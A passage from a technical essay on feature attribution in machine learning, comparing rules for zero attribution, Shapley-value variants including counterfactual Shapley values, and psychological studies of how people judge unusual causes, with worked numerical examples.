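If we judge by the function alone, the box must get a score, because the output would rise to 15 if a clerk typed 2 kg instead of 7. But the association rule forbids a score, because the weight of the box is independent of the weight of the contents. When $y$ is the target or outcome, the rules divide as follows.

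| Rule | Scale reading | Weight of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Function | may score | may score |
| Association | may score | must be zero |
| Added information | may score | must be zero only if the reading is missing from the list |
| Intervention | must be zero | must be zero |
| Causal admissibility | must be zero | must be zero |

The two causal rules require zero attributions for both features because neither swapping the box nor tampering with the scale would change what is inside. The reading predicts the contents' weight very well, but it is an effect of that weight. If we are explaining the model's output instead, causal admissibility does not require either attribution to be zero, since we can hold the reading at 17 kg and change the figure for the box.

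Conditional Shapley values break the association rule here too. A reading of 17 kg on its own leads us to expect 11 kg of contents, because on average half of the extra 2 kg comes from the box. Learning the box's weight then lowers the expectation to 10 kg, whereas learning it first changes nothing, so its score is the average of −1 and 0, or −0.5. Conditional values break all five rules: the function and added-information rules in the copied-input example, the association rule in the box example, and both causal rules in the shark-attack example. They guarantee a score of zero only to a variable that never shifts our expectation, whatever else we already know.

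### The case for the association rule

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) defend the association rule, which they call the statistical association property. They regard it as necessary, though not sufficient, for most intended uses of attributions: checking models and data, making scientific discoveries, and finding out what to change.

One of their examples is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since blood pressure normally rises with age, a good model corrects for age. If the explanation highlights age, a doctor who knows that age is irrelevant to the disease may reject a sound model, and a researcher may look for a link that doesn't exist. Similarly, if a hiring model gives weight to sex, we can't tell from the weight alone whether the model is using sex to predict performance or to remove the influence of sex from some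 other feature.

Suppressors can also get large weights. In another of their examples, the first feature is the target plus noise, and the second is pure noise that correlates with the noise in the first. If the two noise terms have variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, their formula gives the second feature slightly more weight than the first. They list LIME, Integrated Gradients, and marginal and conditional SHAP among the methods that assign importance to suppressors.

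Their most persuasive point, to my mind, is that the function cannot reveal what a feature is for.

The formula $x_1 - x_2$ could also describe profit as revenue minus costs, where revenue and costs vary independently. Costs would then be informative about the target, whereas the box is not, even though the two models are identical.

One answer comes from Janzing and colleagues, who state that the $Y$ they explain is the system's output, not a property of the external world. If someone were tracing an error in the warehouse's software, a zero for the box would hide the clerk's typing mistake. Haufe and colleagues partly concede this, accepting that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses in order to remove the unused ones. A developer who relied on the association rule would remove the box's weight and ruin the model. Pruning is part of checking and correcting a model, so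 the rule can't be necessary for all such work.

A second objection comes from variables that matter only in combination. If two fair coins are tossed and the outcome is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match (exclusive-or), each coin is independent of the outcome. The association rule therefore requires an attribution of zero for both, although together they determine the outcome. This is awkward for Haufe and colleagues, because their own example of a discovery they hope for is that a disease depends on a complex interaction of unknown genes. The counterexample works only if the coins are perfectly fair, since biased coins would each be associated with the outcome, though perhaps too weakly to detect in a small sample.

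The rule is also too permissive for anyone looking for causes. Shark attacks are associated with ice cream profits, and the scale's reading is associated with the contents of the parcel, so the rule allows both features to receive attribution even though neither causes the outcome.

### When the rules agree

*Null importance* defines four of these rules, all except causal admissibility, and adds a fifth based on prediction error. Under the fifth, a variable gets zero if removing it doesn't raise the lowest error that a chosen class of models can reach. The function rule has three versions, from strongest to weakest. It can require the output to be insensitive to the variable everywhere, only near the case at hand, or only to have zero slope with respect to the variable at that exact point.

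The main theorems give conditions under which two rules require the same zeros.

| Rules | They agree if |
|---|---|
| Function and added information | the features fully determine the target and none of them is redundant, with some technical conditions |
| Error and added information | the class of models is rich enough, and the error measure tests the whole predicted distribution |
| Association and intervention | an experimenter assigned the variable at random |

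For the association and added-information rules, the result holds in only one direction. If a variable is independent of the other features and adds no information about the target beyond what they provide, it is also unrelated to the target. The coins show that the reverse is false, since each is unrelated to the outcome on its own but determines it once we know the other.

The function rule and the added-information rule disagree when features are redundant. Let $X_2$ be an exact copy of $X_1$, and let the target be $f(X_1, X_2) = \tfrac12 X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2$. Each feature adds nothing once we know the other, so the added-information rule requires a zero for both. But $f$ depends on both features, since $f(0,0)=0$ and $f(2,0)=1$, so the function rule does not require a zero for either. The input $(2,0)$ never occurs, though, and on every input that does occur, $f$ gives the same output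 as $x_1$ alone or $x_2$ alone. The function rule still treats these three functions differently.

The error rule depends on which models we allow. Suppose $X_1$ lies between −1 and 1, $X_2$ is its square, and the target equals $X_2$. $X_1$ determines $X_2$, so $X_2$ adds no information. But a linear model can't square its inputs, so removing $X_2$ would make its predictions worse.

The added-information rule and the intervention rule give different results for causes that act through other variables. At the first bank, once we know an applicant's savings, knowing whether they have a job adds no information about the decision, but giving everyone a job would raise the approval rate.

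The coins also separate the intervention rule from causal admissibility, just as the investor's choice between buying and shorting does. Forcing the first coin to land heads leaves the outcome at fifty-fifty, but turning it over would have changed the outcome of any single toss. (The table for the paper's simulations lists such variables as causally relevant, which contradicts its own definition.)

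The paper treats several standards of fairness as rules about when a protected attribute such as sex must be irrelevant, and it equates counterfactual fairness with the intervention rule. Suppose software approved men with odd application numbers and women with even ones, and this amounted to half of each group. It would satisfy the intervention rule, because it would still approve half of all applicants if everyone were a man. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision had their sex been different. The software would therefore fail the original definition of counterfactual fairness, proposed by Kusner, Loftus and colleagues in 2017, which compares outcomes for the same individual.

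### What the simulations found

*Null importance* also tests common methods on ten artificial datasets. Each has six features with a designed role and twelve that are pure noise. The test measures the share of a method's total score that falls on irrelevant features under each definition of irrelevance, using the same scores each time.

In one dataset, every feature that affects the response has a closely correlated partner that does not. Simple correlation gives these partners high scores, which is an error under every rule except the association rule. The knockoff method, which compares each feature with a synthetic imitation, pushes the partners' scores toward zero, more reliably with more data.

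In another dataset, features form causal chains, and only the last feature in each chain directly affects the response. SAGE, which computes Shapley values from prediction error, performs worst on this dataset. It credits the earlier features because they improve predictions whenever the later ones are missing from the coalition. MinShap, which uses a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average, assigns the earlier features zero. But it also assigns zero to every feature in the datasets built on interactions, because no feature in them is useful alone.

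When the response depends on pairs of nearly identical features, retraining the model without one feature at a time makes almost every feature look unimportant, because the model can use the remaining copy instead. Integrated Gradients gives both copies high scores.

Some of these disagreements follow directly from the definitions, but others are failures of estimation. Retraining without each feature should in principle detect interactions, but it missed them because the retrained models had not learned them well enough, a problem that a clearer question would not have solved.

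The paper also compares twelve methods on 461 breast tumors, with 300 molecular measurements for each. The model's predictions change sharply with the protein beta-catenin, and Integrated Gradients gave it a high score, but according to the knockoff method it added no information to the other measurements. For one microRNA, the pattern was roughly the reverse. MinShap gave all 300 measurements a score of zero. Nobody knows the right answers for these tumors, so the comparison shows only that the choice of method affects which molecules a laboratory would study next.

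### How much depends on the explanandum

Sarpong and Commey hold that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. But specifying what is being explained does remove one conflict, between the function rule and causal admissibility. If we are explaining a model's output by inputs that we can set separately, then causal admissibility, like the function rule, requires a zero for an input exactly when no change to it would alter the output, whatever the other inputs are. Janzing and colleagues' demand is therefore causal admissibility applied to software, and the box gets a zero only when we ask about the parcel's contents.

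Other conflicts remain after we name the explanandum. If the explanandum is the weight of the contents, the scale's reading may count as evidence but not as a cause, so we also have to say whether we want to predict the weight or explain it. With the coins, we have to say whether we mean one toss or the long run.

Even when we are explaining the model's output, we have to choose between changes to the inputs and changes to the world. Retyping the box's weight changes the output, but putting the same goods in a different box doesn't, because the reading changes by the same amount as the box's weight. The box's do-Shapley value is −1, compared with a marginal score of −2. A causal model with separate variables for the box and the typed weight would let us ask about either kind of change.

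Features that are exact copies of each other are harder to score. If we count only combinations of inputs that can occur, neither copy can change without the other, so both score zero and nothing explains the output. If we also count impossible combinations, the scores depend on how the model handles inputs it will never receive.

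## How can a score be built that respects the zero rule?

The do-Shapley value gives the wrong score to the approved applicant's missing job because it averages over people unlike her. To avoid this mistake, a score must be computed from her own case, keeping what the facts reveal about her background factors and changing only the explanatory variables. Lee and colleagues construct such a score, the counterfactual Shapley value, which averages many comparisons between what happened and what would have happened if some variables had taken more ordinary values.

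### Borrowing values from another case

The ordinary values come from another case, picked at random. Let $u$ be the unit we want to explain and $u'$ the other unit. For a set $Z$ of explanatory variables, the natural total effect is

$$\text{NTE}(Z, Y \mid u' \to u) = Y(u) - Y_{Z(u')}(u).$$

Here $Z(u')$ denotes the values of the variables in $Z$ for the other unit, $u'$. We give $u$ those values, keep its background factors fixed and recompute every other variable. The effect is the actual outcome minus the outcome after this change.

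The facts $e$ rarely tell us exactly which unit we are dealing with, so we average over all units that match them, and over comparison units from the whole population:

$$\text{NTE}(Z, Y \mid e) = \mathbb E_{u' \sim P(U),\; u \sim P(U \mid e)}\big[\,Y(u) - Y_{Z(u')}(u)\,\big].$$

(In Lee and colleagues' main text, the formula draws $u$ from the whole population too, which would make the facts irrelevant. Their proofs draw it from the matching units, as here.)

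The refused applicant has neither a job nor savings. If we replace her employment status with that of a random applicant, she has a one-in-three chance of approval, because half of applicants have a job and a job would have given her savings with probability two thirds. Her actual outcome is 0, so the natural total effect of her job status is −1/3. If we replace her savings instead, she is approved half the time, so the effect is −1/2. Replacing both also gives −1/2, because the model uses only savings.

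Geneticists use a similar comparison. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, imagine a non-identical twin who grows up in the same environment but whose genes are drawn independently. They measure heritability by how much the twins' traits would differ on average. This measure describes variation across a population, whereas a natural total effect concerns one event.

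### Why one variable at a time is not enough

Suppose it rains on half of all days, the sprinkler runs on half of all days, and the two are independent. The grass is wet if either happens, and today both happened.

To find the effect of the rain, we replace today's weather with that of a random day. The random day is dry half the time, but the sprinkler still wets the grass, so the effect is $1 - 1 = 0$. The effect of the sprinkler is 0 for the same reason. If we replace both, the grass is dry only when the random day had neither rain nor sprinkler, which has probability 1/4. The joint effect is $1 - \tfrac34 = \tfrac14$. Someone who tested only one variable at a time would conclude that neither the rain nor the sprinkler contributed to the wet grass.

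In other cases, the single effects add up to more than the joint effect. Suppose that a forest burns only if lightning strikes while it is dry, that each condition has probability 1/2, and that both held today. Replacing either one prevents the fire half the time, so each has an effect of 1/2. Replacing both prevents it three quarters of the time, so the joint effect is 3/4. The single effects total 1 because their sum counts some prevented fires twice.

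Advertising raises the same problem. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Conditional Counterfactual Causal Effect for Individual Attribution* (2023) that television advertisements may achieve little alone but much more alongside print ones. Their paper defines an effect for a whole set of causes, given what we know about one individual. This effect compares the outcome if every cause in the set were present with the outcome if every one were absent. For the rain and the sprinkler together it is 1 instead of 1/4, because it always uses a dry day and an idle sprinkler as the baseline. The measure doesn't divide the effect among the causes in the set.

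### What one variable adds

To divide up a joint effect, Lee and colleagues ask how much the effect of a set grows when one more variable joins it. They call this the generalized direct effect of $X$, given $Z$:

$$\text{GDE}_Z(X, Y \mid e) = \text{NTE}(Z \cup \{X\}, Y \mid e) - \text{NTE}(Z, Y \mid e).$$

For a single pair of units, this equals

$$Y_{Z(u')}(u) - Y_{Z(u'),\,X(u')}(u).$$

We first replace the variables in $Z$, then replace $X$ as well, and see how much the outcome changes at the second step. The rain adds 0 to the empty set and 1/4 to the set that contains the sprinkler.

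The word "direct" is a little misleading, because variables outside $Z$ can still change in response. The refused applicant's job status adds −1/3 when $Z$ is empty, and all of this effect passes through her savings. Once savings are in $Z$, her job status adds nothing.

The decomposition theorem states that these additions always account for the whole joint effect. For any order $X_1, \dots, X_n$ of the explanatory variables,

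$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{GDE}_{\{X_1,\dots,X_{i-1}\}}(X_i, Y \mid e) = \text{NTE}(\{X_1,\dots,X_n\}, Y \mid e).$$

Lee and colleagues prove this by induction, but it also follows from adding the terms. Each term is the effect of a set minus the effect of the previous, smaller set, so the intermediate effects cancel and the sum is the effect of the full set minus the effect of the empty set. The empty set has zero effect because it replaces nothing.

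The order still matters for how the variables share the total. With the grass, whichever variable comes second gets the whole 1/4. The counterfactual Shapley value treats all orders equally and takes the average:

$$\phi_X = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \text{GDE}_{\pi_{<X}}(X, Y \mid e),$$

where $\pi$ runs over all orders and $\pi_{<X}$ is the set of variables that come before $X$. The rain and the sprinkler each score $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac18$. As Li and colleagues spell out, this is the ordinary Shapley formula with the natural total effect as its value function. A variable "joins the coalition" when we replace its actual value, whereas in the three older versions it joins when we fix its actual value.

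At the first bank, the method gives these results:

| Applicant | Effect of job | Effect of savings | Effect of both | Score for job | Score for savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, no job, no savings | −1/3 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| Approved, savings but no job | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The approved applicant's job now gets the required zero instead of −1/8. The refused applicant's job score moves further from zero, from −1/8 to −1/6, because the facts rule out that she is someone who saves whatever happens.

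When there is only one explanatory variable, with two possible values, and both the cause and the outcome occurred, the score simplifies to

$$\phi_X = P(\text{no cause}) \times P(\text{no outcome without the cause} \mid \text{both occurred}).$$

The second factor is called the probability of necessity. Zhao and colleagues note that it closely matches the reasoning in lawsuits, where a court asks whether the plaintiff would have suffered the damage if the defendant had not acted.

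For Alice's flu shot, the probability of necessity is zero, so the score is zero. In the altered population, the shot must have made her ill, and nine people in ten don't get the shot, so the score is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. If the shot gives flu to only one person in a million, it is very unlikely to have made her ill, so the score is about $0.9 \times 0.0001 = 0.00009$. The do-Shapley value is about −0.81 in all three cases.

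### Why the zero rule holds

The proof that these scores are causally admissible is short. Suppose there is an absence of causation from $X$ to $Y$. Then in every unit $u$ that matches the facts, once we fix any set $Z$ of the other explanatory variables at any values $z$, the outcome is the same whatever value we give to $X$. If we leave $X$ alone instead, it still takes some value, so the outcome is the same again. Therefore

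$$Y_{z}(u) = Y_{z,\,x'}(u) \quad \text{for every } x'.$$

Now let $z$ and $x'$ be the values from a comparison unit, $Z(u')$ and $X(u')$. The equation becomes

$$Y_{Z(u')}(u) - Y_{Z(u'),\,X(u')}(u) = 0,$$

so the generalized direct effect is zero for this pair of units. The same holds for every set $Z$, every comparison unit and every matching unit. The score is an average of these zeros, so it is zero.

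The step that matters is the restriction to matching units, since the equation may fail for people who don't match the facts.

The proof would also work if we gave some orders more weight than others, or drew the comparison values from a different population. The zero rule therefore gives us a reason to use the facts of the case, but we need other reasons to weight all orders equally or to compare with the population at large.

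### Choosing the comparison

An earlier and a later use of the formula make different comparisons. *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* compares the actual case with a single reference case, such as the same day in the previous week. Its running example is a computer system that crashes when its load reaches 0.9. Three inputs, all of them on, add 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 to the load. The third alone is enough to crash the system, and so are the first two together.

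If the reference case has all three inputs off, the formula gives 2/3 to the third input and 1/6 to each of the others. But each input is normally on half the time, and if we draw the reference case from this distribution, as Lee and colleagues would, the scores fall to 5/24 for the third input and 1/12 for each of the others. The total is smaller because an ordinary case would itself crash fairly often. The third input's score also falls from four times the first's to two and a half times.

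Li and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison agent can change an explanation. Their agent takes 13 steps on a small grid to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. When they compare it with an agent that acts at random, every step gets similar credit, though the amount tapers off after the door opens. When they compare it with an agent that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because that agent would have taken them anyway. The credit goes instead to fetching the key, opening the door and making the moves in the first room that the comparison agent wouldn't have made.

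Neither explanation is wrong. They answer different questions, and someone who reads the scores needs to know which comparison produced them.

The comparison can also affect scores that seem like they should be zero. In Li and colleagues' game with a skill branch and a luck branch, suppose the agent acts at random, takes the luck branch and wins the coin toss, for a reward of 1. Its last action had no effect on the toss. That action gets a score of zero if we compare the agent with its own usual behavior, as Li and colleagues do in training.

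Now suppose we compare the agent with a player who also picks a branch at random but always makes the right last move on the skill branch. Replacing only the first action lowers the expected reward to 3/4, because half the time the agent reaches the skill branch, where it guesses. Replacing both actions leaves the expected reward at 1. The last action's score is therefore $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12\big(0 - \tfrac14\big) = -\tfrac18$.

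Causal admissibility allows this result, but it is odd because the action was harmless on the branch where the agent took it. The −1/8 instead measures how badly the agent would have played on the other branch.

### When the scores equal marginal Shapley values

For one important kind of question, counterfactual Shapley values are not new. In these questions, the explanandum is the output of a known function $f$, all of its inputs are on the list of explanatory variables, and we treat the inputs as causally unlinked, so that changing one leaves the others as they were. The clerk who edits an application form is in this situation.

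No unobserved factor now affects the output, and no input responds to a change in another. If we replace the inputs in $Z$, the rest keep their actual values $x_{\bar Z}$. The natural total effect is

$$\text{NTE}(Z) = f(x) - \mathbb E\big[f(X_Z, x_{\bar Z})\big].$$

The marginal value function is $v(A) = \mathbb E[f(x_A, X_{\bar A})]$. If $N$ is the set of all inputs, then $v(N) = f(x)$, and $v(N \setminus Z)$ is the expectation in the formula above. So

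$$\text{NTE}(Z) = v(N) - v(N \setminus Z).$$

Game theorists call the right-hand side the dual of $v$. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) explains that $v$ measures what a coalition produces, while the dual measures the shortfall if that coalition is missing. The two games have the same Shapley values.

To see why, take any order and let $Z$ be the inputs that come before input $i$. In the dual game, input $i$ adds

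$$v(N \setminus Z) - v\big(N \setminus (Z \cup \{i\})\big).$$

This equals what $i$ adds in the original game when it joins the inputs that come after it, which is what it adds when the order is reversed. The average over all orders includes every order and its reverse, so the two averages are equal.

The wet grass example meets these conditions because neither the rain nor the sprinkler affects the other. With the marginal value function, the rain adds 1/4 if it comes first, because it raises the chance of wet grass from 3/4 to 1, and nothing if it comes second. With natural total effects, it adds nothing if it comes first and 1/4 if it comes second. Both methods therefore give the rain an average of 1/8.

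This works even if the inputs are strongly correlated, as long as we can change one without changing another. Both methods draw the replacement values together from the same population, so the correlations affect both in the same way.

Marginal Shapley values therefore satisfy causal admissibility when they explain software through inputs we can set separately. Lee and colleagues list Janzing and colleagues' method among those that violate the criterion, but it gives the same scores as Lee and colleagues' method for the question Janzing and colleagues asked.

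(A method with a similar name, Counterfactual SHAP, is different. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) keeps the usual SHAP calculation and changes only the cases that supply the replacement values.)

The two methods can give different scores when features cause one another. For example, the refused applicant's job gets a marginal score of 0 but a counterfactual score of −1/6. Heskes and colleagues similarly criticize marginal values for capturing only direct effects and so ignoring root causes, such as genetic markers, that act through other features.

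The methods can also differ when unobserved factors matter. Alice's flu shot is the only explanatory variable, so there are no links between features. But the marginal score for the shot, computed from the best possible predictor of flu, is −0.81 instead of 0, because the calculation doesn't use the fact that Alice got ill.

### Does this capture the whole causal history?

Lee and colleagues claim that natural total effects fully capture an event's causal history in Lewis's sense. They prove some parts of this claim and argue for others.

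They prove that the effects, together with the actual outcome, contain the same information as a complete list of how each unit's outcome would respond to every setting of every group of explanatory variables. The proof rearranges the definition of an effect, since the outcome after a change is the actual outcome minus the effect of the change. It assumes that every combination of values occurs in some unit, which is not true in their shark-attack example because shark attacks and ice cream sales always rise and fall together.

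They also prove that we can't safely ignore large groups of variables. Suppose a dozen managers refer a candidate for a job, and she also passes an interview. One referral or a passed interview is enough for an offer. At company A, she would have failed the interview without a referral, while at company B she would have passed it anyway. Removing eleven referrals changes nothing at either company. If we remove all twelve, she loses the offer at A but not at B, so we can tell the companies apart only if we consider all twelve referrals together. The same argument works for any number of managers.

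However, it is debatable whether the causes of the offer differ between the two companies. Lee and colleagues judge that the referrals are the only cause at A, while both the referrals and the interview are causes at B. This doesn't fit well with their own criterion, causal admissibility. If we remove the referrals at A and then set the interview result ourselves, the offer depends on that result, so the criterion doesn't require a score of zero for the interview at either company.

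The biggest step is inferring what caused an outcome from how it would respond to changes. Lee and colleagues say they "argue" for this step, but there is a good reason to doubt it. In the example of the building with the standby generator, suppose the mains supply and the generator are each available half the time, independently, and both are available now. If these are the only two explanatory variables, every natural total effect is the same as for the rain and the sprinkler. The idle generator therefore scores 1/8, just like the sprinkler.

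An analyst could separate the two cases by recording whether the generator is supplying power, but the theorem doesn't specify which variables to record. It also couldn't settle the matter without a definition of causation, and *Causes and Explanations*, a well-known attempt at one, notes that philosophers have struggled with this problem since at least Hume. The theorem establishes that the effects capture everything about how the outcome depends on the listed variables, which is valuable but isn't the whole causal history.

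The scores contain much less information than the effects. Ten variables form 1,023 non-empty sets, each with its own natural total effect, and the method reduces all of these to ten numbers. Positive and negative additions can cancel out, so Lee and colleagues also define an extended score that reports their variance. Even without cancellation, different situations can produce the same scores. If the grass had a moisture level, and the rain and the sprinkler each raised it by 1/4, each would again score 1/8. Stopping the rain would then make the grass drier, whereas in the original example it would make no difference.

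## Should unusual causes score higher?

Counterfactual Shapley values compare the case being explained with cases drawn at random from the population, so a cause's score depends on how common that cause is. It is debatable whether it should. Suppose lightning strikes a forest and starts a fire. The fire needed oxygen as much as lightning, but if asked why the forest burned, most people would name the lightning rather than the oxygen.

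Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, offered a psychological account of the preference for unusual causes. They proposed that an event prompts people to construct a standard of comparison on the spot, from similar experiences and alternatives they can imagine. We can easily imagine the same day without lightning, but we hardly ever think of air without oxygen. Lee and colleagues quote the paper's statement that "A cause must be an event that could easily have been otherwise."

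The theory also describes a tendency to associate more regret with a bad outcome when it follows exceptional rather than routine behavior. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) replicated this finding in two pre-registered studies with 684 participants. This is good evidence that people compare events with what is normal, but regret isn't a judgment about causes, so we can't use it to decide how to score causes.

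### The criterion

Lee and colleagues turn the idea into their third criterion, causal normality. It compares two causal models that have the same variables and in which changing a particular cause would affect the outcome in the same way. In the model where the cause is more unusual, meaning only that it occurs less often, its score must be higher if it raised the outcome and further below zero if it lowered the outcome.

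For example, a dry spell is more unusual in a tropical rainforest than in a forest that is dry half the time. If lightning starts a fire in each, and neither fire would have started without the dryness, dryness must score higher in the rainforest.

(In symbols, Lee and colleagues' definition appears to have its two models swapped, since it calls a cause more unusual in the model where alternatives that would have lowered the outcome are less likely. It also places contradictory conditions on causes that matter only in some circumstances. Lightning makes no difference without oxygen, so no change in its frequency could satisfy the printed definition. The version in words avoids both problems.)

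The criterion does not compare two causes of the same event. If we multiplied every score for oxygen by a thousand in a set of scores that satisfied it, the new scores would satisfy it too, and oxygen could then outrank lightning. The ranking people find natural has to come from the scoring method.

### Where the gap comes from

In Lee and colleagues' example, a fire occurs exactly when lightning and oxygen are both present. Suppose lightning has probability 0.01 and oxygen 0.99, the two are independent, and both are present.

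If we replace the lightning with its value on a random occasion, there is a 0.99 chance that the fire disappears, so the natural total effect of lightning is 0.99. The effect of oxygen is only 0.01, because a random occasion almost always has oxygen. If we replace both, the fire remains with probability $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$, so the joint effect is 0.9901. Averaging over the two orders gives

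$$\phi_{\text{lightning}} = \tfrac12(0.99) + \tfrac12(0.9901 - 0.01) \approx 0.985,$$

$$\phi_{\text{oxygen}} = \tfrac12(0.01) + \tfrac12(0.9901 - 0.99) \approx 0.005.$$

The gap comes entirely from comparing the fire with ordinary occasions. If we compared it with a fixed case that had neither lightning nor oxygen, all three effects would be 1 and each cause would score 1/2. If we exchanged the two probabilities, so that lightning was common and oxygen rare, oxygen would score 0.985.

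More generally, let $c$ be the probability of the cause we are scoring and $a$ the probability of the other cause, with the two independent and both present. The score is

$$\tfrac12(1-c)(1+a) \ \text{ if both are needed}, \qquad \tfrac12(1-c)(1-a) \ \text{ if either is enough}.$$

Both formulas contain the factor $1-c$, so the score rises as the cause becomes rarer. With the same chance of lightning as before, dryness scores about 0.25 in the forest that is dry half the time and about 0.48 in the forest that is dry 5 percent of the time.

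### Pearl's match

Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, reaches the same verdict about a struck match and oxygen by a different route. He compares their probabilities of sufficiency. For a cause $X$ and an outcome $Y$, this is

$$PS = P(Y_{X=1} = 1 \mid X=0,\, Y=0).$$

We look at situations with neither the cause nor the outcome and ask how often adding the cause would produce the outcome. If matches are struck 1 percent of the time and oxygen is present 99 percent of the time, striking a match where nobody had struck one would start a fire 99 percent of the time. Adding oxygen where there was none would start a fire only 1 percent of the time, because a match would rarely have been struck.

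(Pearl's own derivation takes into account only that there was no fire, not that the cause was absent. If both factors were independent coin tosses, this would give 1/3, whereas his definition gives 1/2.)

The match's probability of sufficiency is high because oxygen is common, and it doesn't depend on how often people strike matches. If they struck matches half the time, it would still be 0.99, but the match's counterfactual Shapley value would fall from 0.985 to about 0.5.

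Pearl also considers the view that oxygen merely enables the fire. He notes that epidemiologists would normally call oxygen an "effect modifier" instead of a cause. To a chemist the roles are reversed, since fire is oxidation and the match only supplies heat. Oxygen and the match play the same role in the formula for the fire. Pearl thinks people distinguish causes from enablers partly by how easily they can manipulate each factor and partly by its probability of sufficiency.

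The probability of sufficiency is seriously flawed as a score for an individual case because it describes situations where the cause and the outcome were both absent, and so leaves out what is known about a case where both were present. Alice, the student who slept well and got a high score, would have done just as well after a bad night. But among students who slept badly and got low scores, two thirds would have scored high with good sleep. The probability of sufficiency for sleep is therefore 2/3, although causal admissibility requires a zero for Alice. Lee and colleagues list this measure as admissible, which seems to be a mistake.

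### What people say when one frequency changes

Rarity and sufficiency both favor the lightning because lightning is rare and oxygen is common. To find out which of these matters to people, we have to change one frequency at a time, as psychologists have done with short stories.

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, describe a 2015 study in which a player named Alex tosses a coin and rolls two dice. Alex wins if the coin lands heads and the dice total exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 2 in one version, which makes a high enough roll almost certain, and 11 in the other, which makes it very unlikely. In both versions, the coin lands heads and Alex rolls a 12 and wins.

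Participants were less inclined to say that Alex won because of the coin toss when the dice roll was unlikely to succeed. When the rules changed so that either the coin or the dice could win the game, the difficulty of the roll did not affect how they judged the coin.

Icard and colleagues then asked about the cause whose normality changed. They ran two online experiments, each with 480 participants in the United States, who each read one version of one story. In one story, a motion detector goes off when Billy and Suzy enter a room. The detector needs two people in some versions and only one in others, and Billy either is or isn't supposed to be there. Participants rated their agreement that Billy caused the detector to go off, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The second experiment replaced broken rules with improbable events.

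| What changed | What the outcome needed | Average rating if normal | Average rating if abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the act broke a rule | Both causes | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Whether the act broke a rule | Either cause | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| How probable the event was | Both causes | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| How probable the event was | Either cause | 4.67 | 3.89 |

People gave the abnormal one of two causes more weight when the outcome needed both, and less when either was enough. Icard and colleagues call the second effect "abnormal deflation". They had predicted it from a formula designed to fit earlier findings, and they knew of no previous work that had considered it.

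The averages leave out participants who failed comprehension questions about the story, 54 in the first experiment and 110 in the second. The second number is large, but the reversal appeared in both experiments, and its size did not differ significantly between stories.

The formula combines two questions about a cause. Was it necessary, given what else actually happened? And would it have been sufficient if other circumstances had varied as they normally do? The weights depend on how normal the cause is:

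$$\kappa = P(\text{cause absent}) \times \text{necessity} + P(\text{cause present}) \times \text{sufficiency}.$$

The idea is that people imagine situations at random, with normal ones coming to mind more often. If they imagine the cause as absent, they check whether it was necessary, and if they imagine it as present, they check whether it was sufficient. When both causes are needed, an abnormal cause scores high because people mostly imagine it as absent, and the outcome would not have happened without it. When either cause is enough, imagining the abnormal one as absent lowers its score, because the outcome would have happened anyway.

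We can apply all three measures to Alex's game. Each entry gives the score when the roll is almost certain to succeed, then the score when it is very unlikely to succeed.

| Cause | What a win needs | Effect on people's ratings | Counterfactual Shapley value | Probability of sufficiency | Icard and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Both | Rise | 0.02 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.51 → 0.99 |
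| Coin | Both | Fall | 0.49 → 0.26 | 0.97 → 0.03 | 0.99 → 0.51 |
| Dice | Either | Fall | 0.01 → 0.24 | 1 → 1 | 0.97 → 0.03 |
| Coin | Either | No change | 0.01 → 0.24 | 1 → 1 | 0.50 → 0.50 |

(The ratings for the coin come from the 2015 study, and those for the dice from the 2017 experiment on improbable events.)

Counterfactual Shapley values match people's judgments when a win needs both causes, but not when either cause alone is enough. The probability of sufficiency matches those judgments in both coin rows but in neither dice row.

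Any attribution that satisfies causal normality, not just Shapley values, has the mismatch in the third row. The criterion requires the dice to score higher when a successful roll is less likely, even if the coin alone would have won the game. Such an attribution therefore disagrees with the experiments whenever either cause is enough to win.

Lee and colleagues justify the criterion by what people prefer, so they should either reverse it in these cases or justify it some other way.

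Adopting Icard and colleagues' measure instead would create new problems. They present it as an account of how people judge causes, not of what causal strength is, and they leave its general definition open. Under their simplest suggested definition of sufficiency, the measure could give a nonzero score to a variable with no effect. In the ice cream example, shark attacks would score 1/4, because profits are high half the time regardless of shark attacks. Their other suggestion, which amounts to Pearl's probability of sufficiency, gives shark attacks a score of zero but still gives Alice's sleep a nonzero score.

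### Is it about causes or about blame?

People might also give a rule-breaker a higher rating because they want to blame someone. Icard and colleagues argue that deflation is evidence against this view, since Billy is no less blameworthy when the detector needs only one person. They accept that blame may play some part. In the one story with a good outcome, breaking a rule raised the rating less, perhaps because participants were reluctant to credit a wrongdoer.

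In *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) showed participants animations of physical interactions and found the same patterns as in the stories about people. This also suggests that blame isn't the whole explanation.

Other results fit less well. *Following the FAD* tested three theories of causation, two of which take normality into account, on variations of a simple scenario. In several variations, none of the theories matched ordinary people's answers. The paper draws on a rival view that ties everyday causal claims to responsibility. What the people in a story know may also affect judgments, and *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, by Kirfel and Lagnado, points out that researchers often neglect this.

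Factors other than normality also affect how people rank causes. *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* describes a case in which Mike knocks over a bottle and Peter stops Jack from catching it. The spill depended on both Mike and Peter, but most people think Mike caused it more than Peter did. If the two actions were equally common and independent, the formula above would give Mike and Peter the same score.

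### Rarity as a guide to what to say

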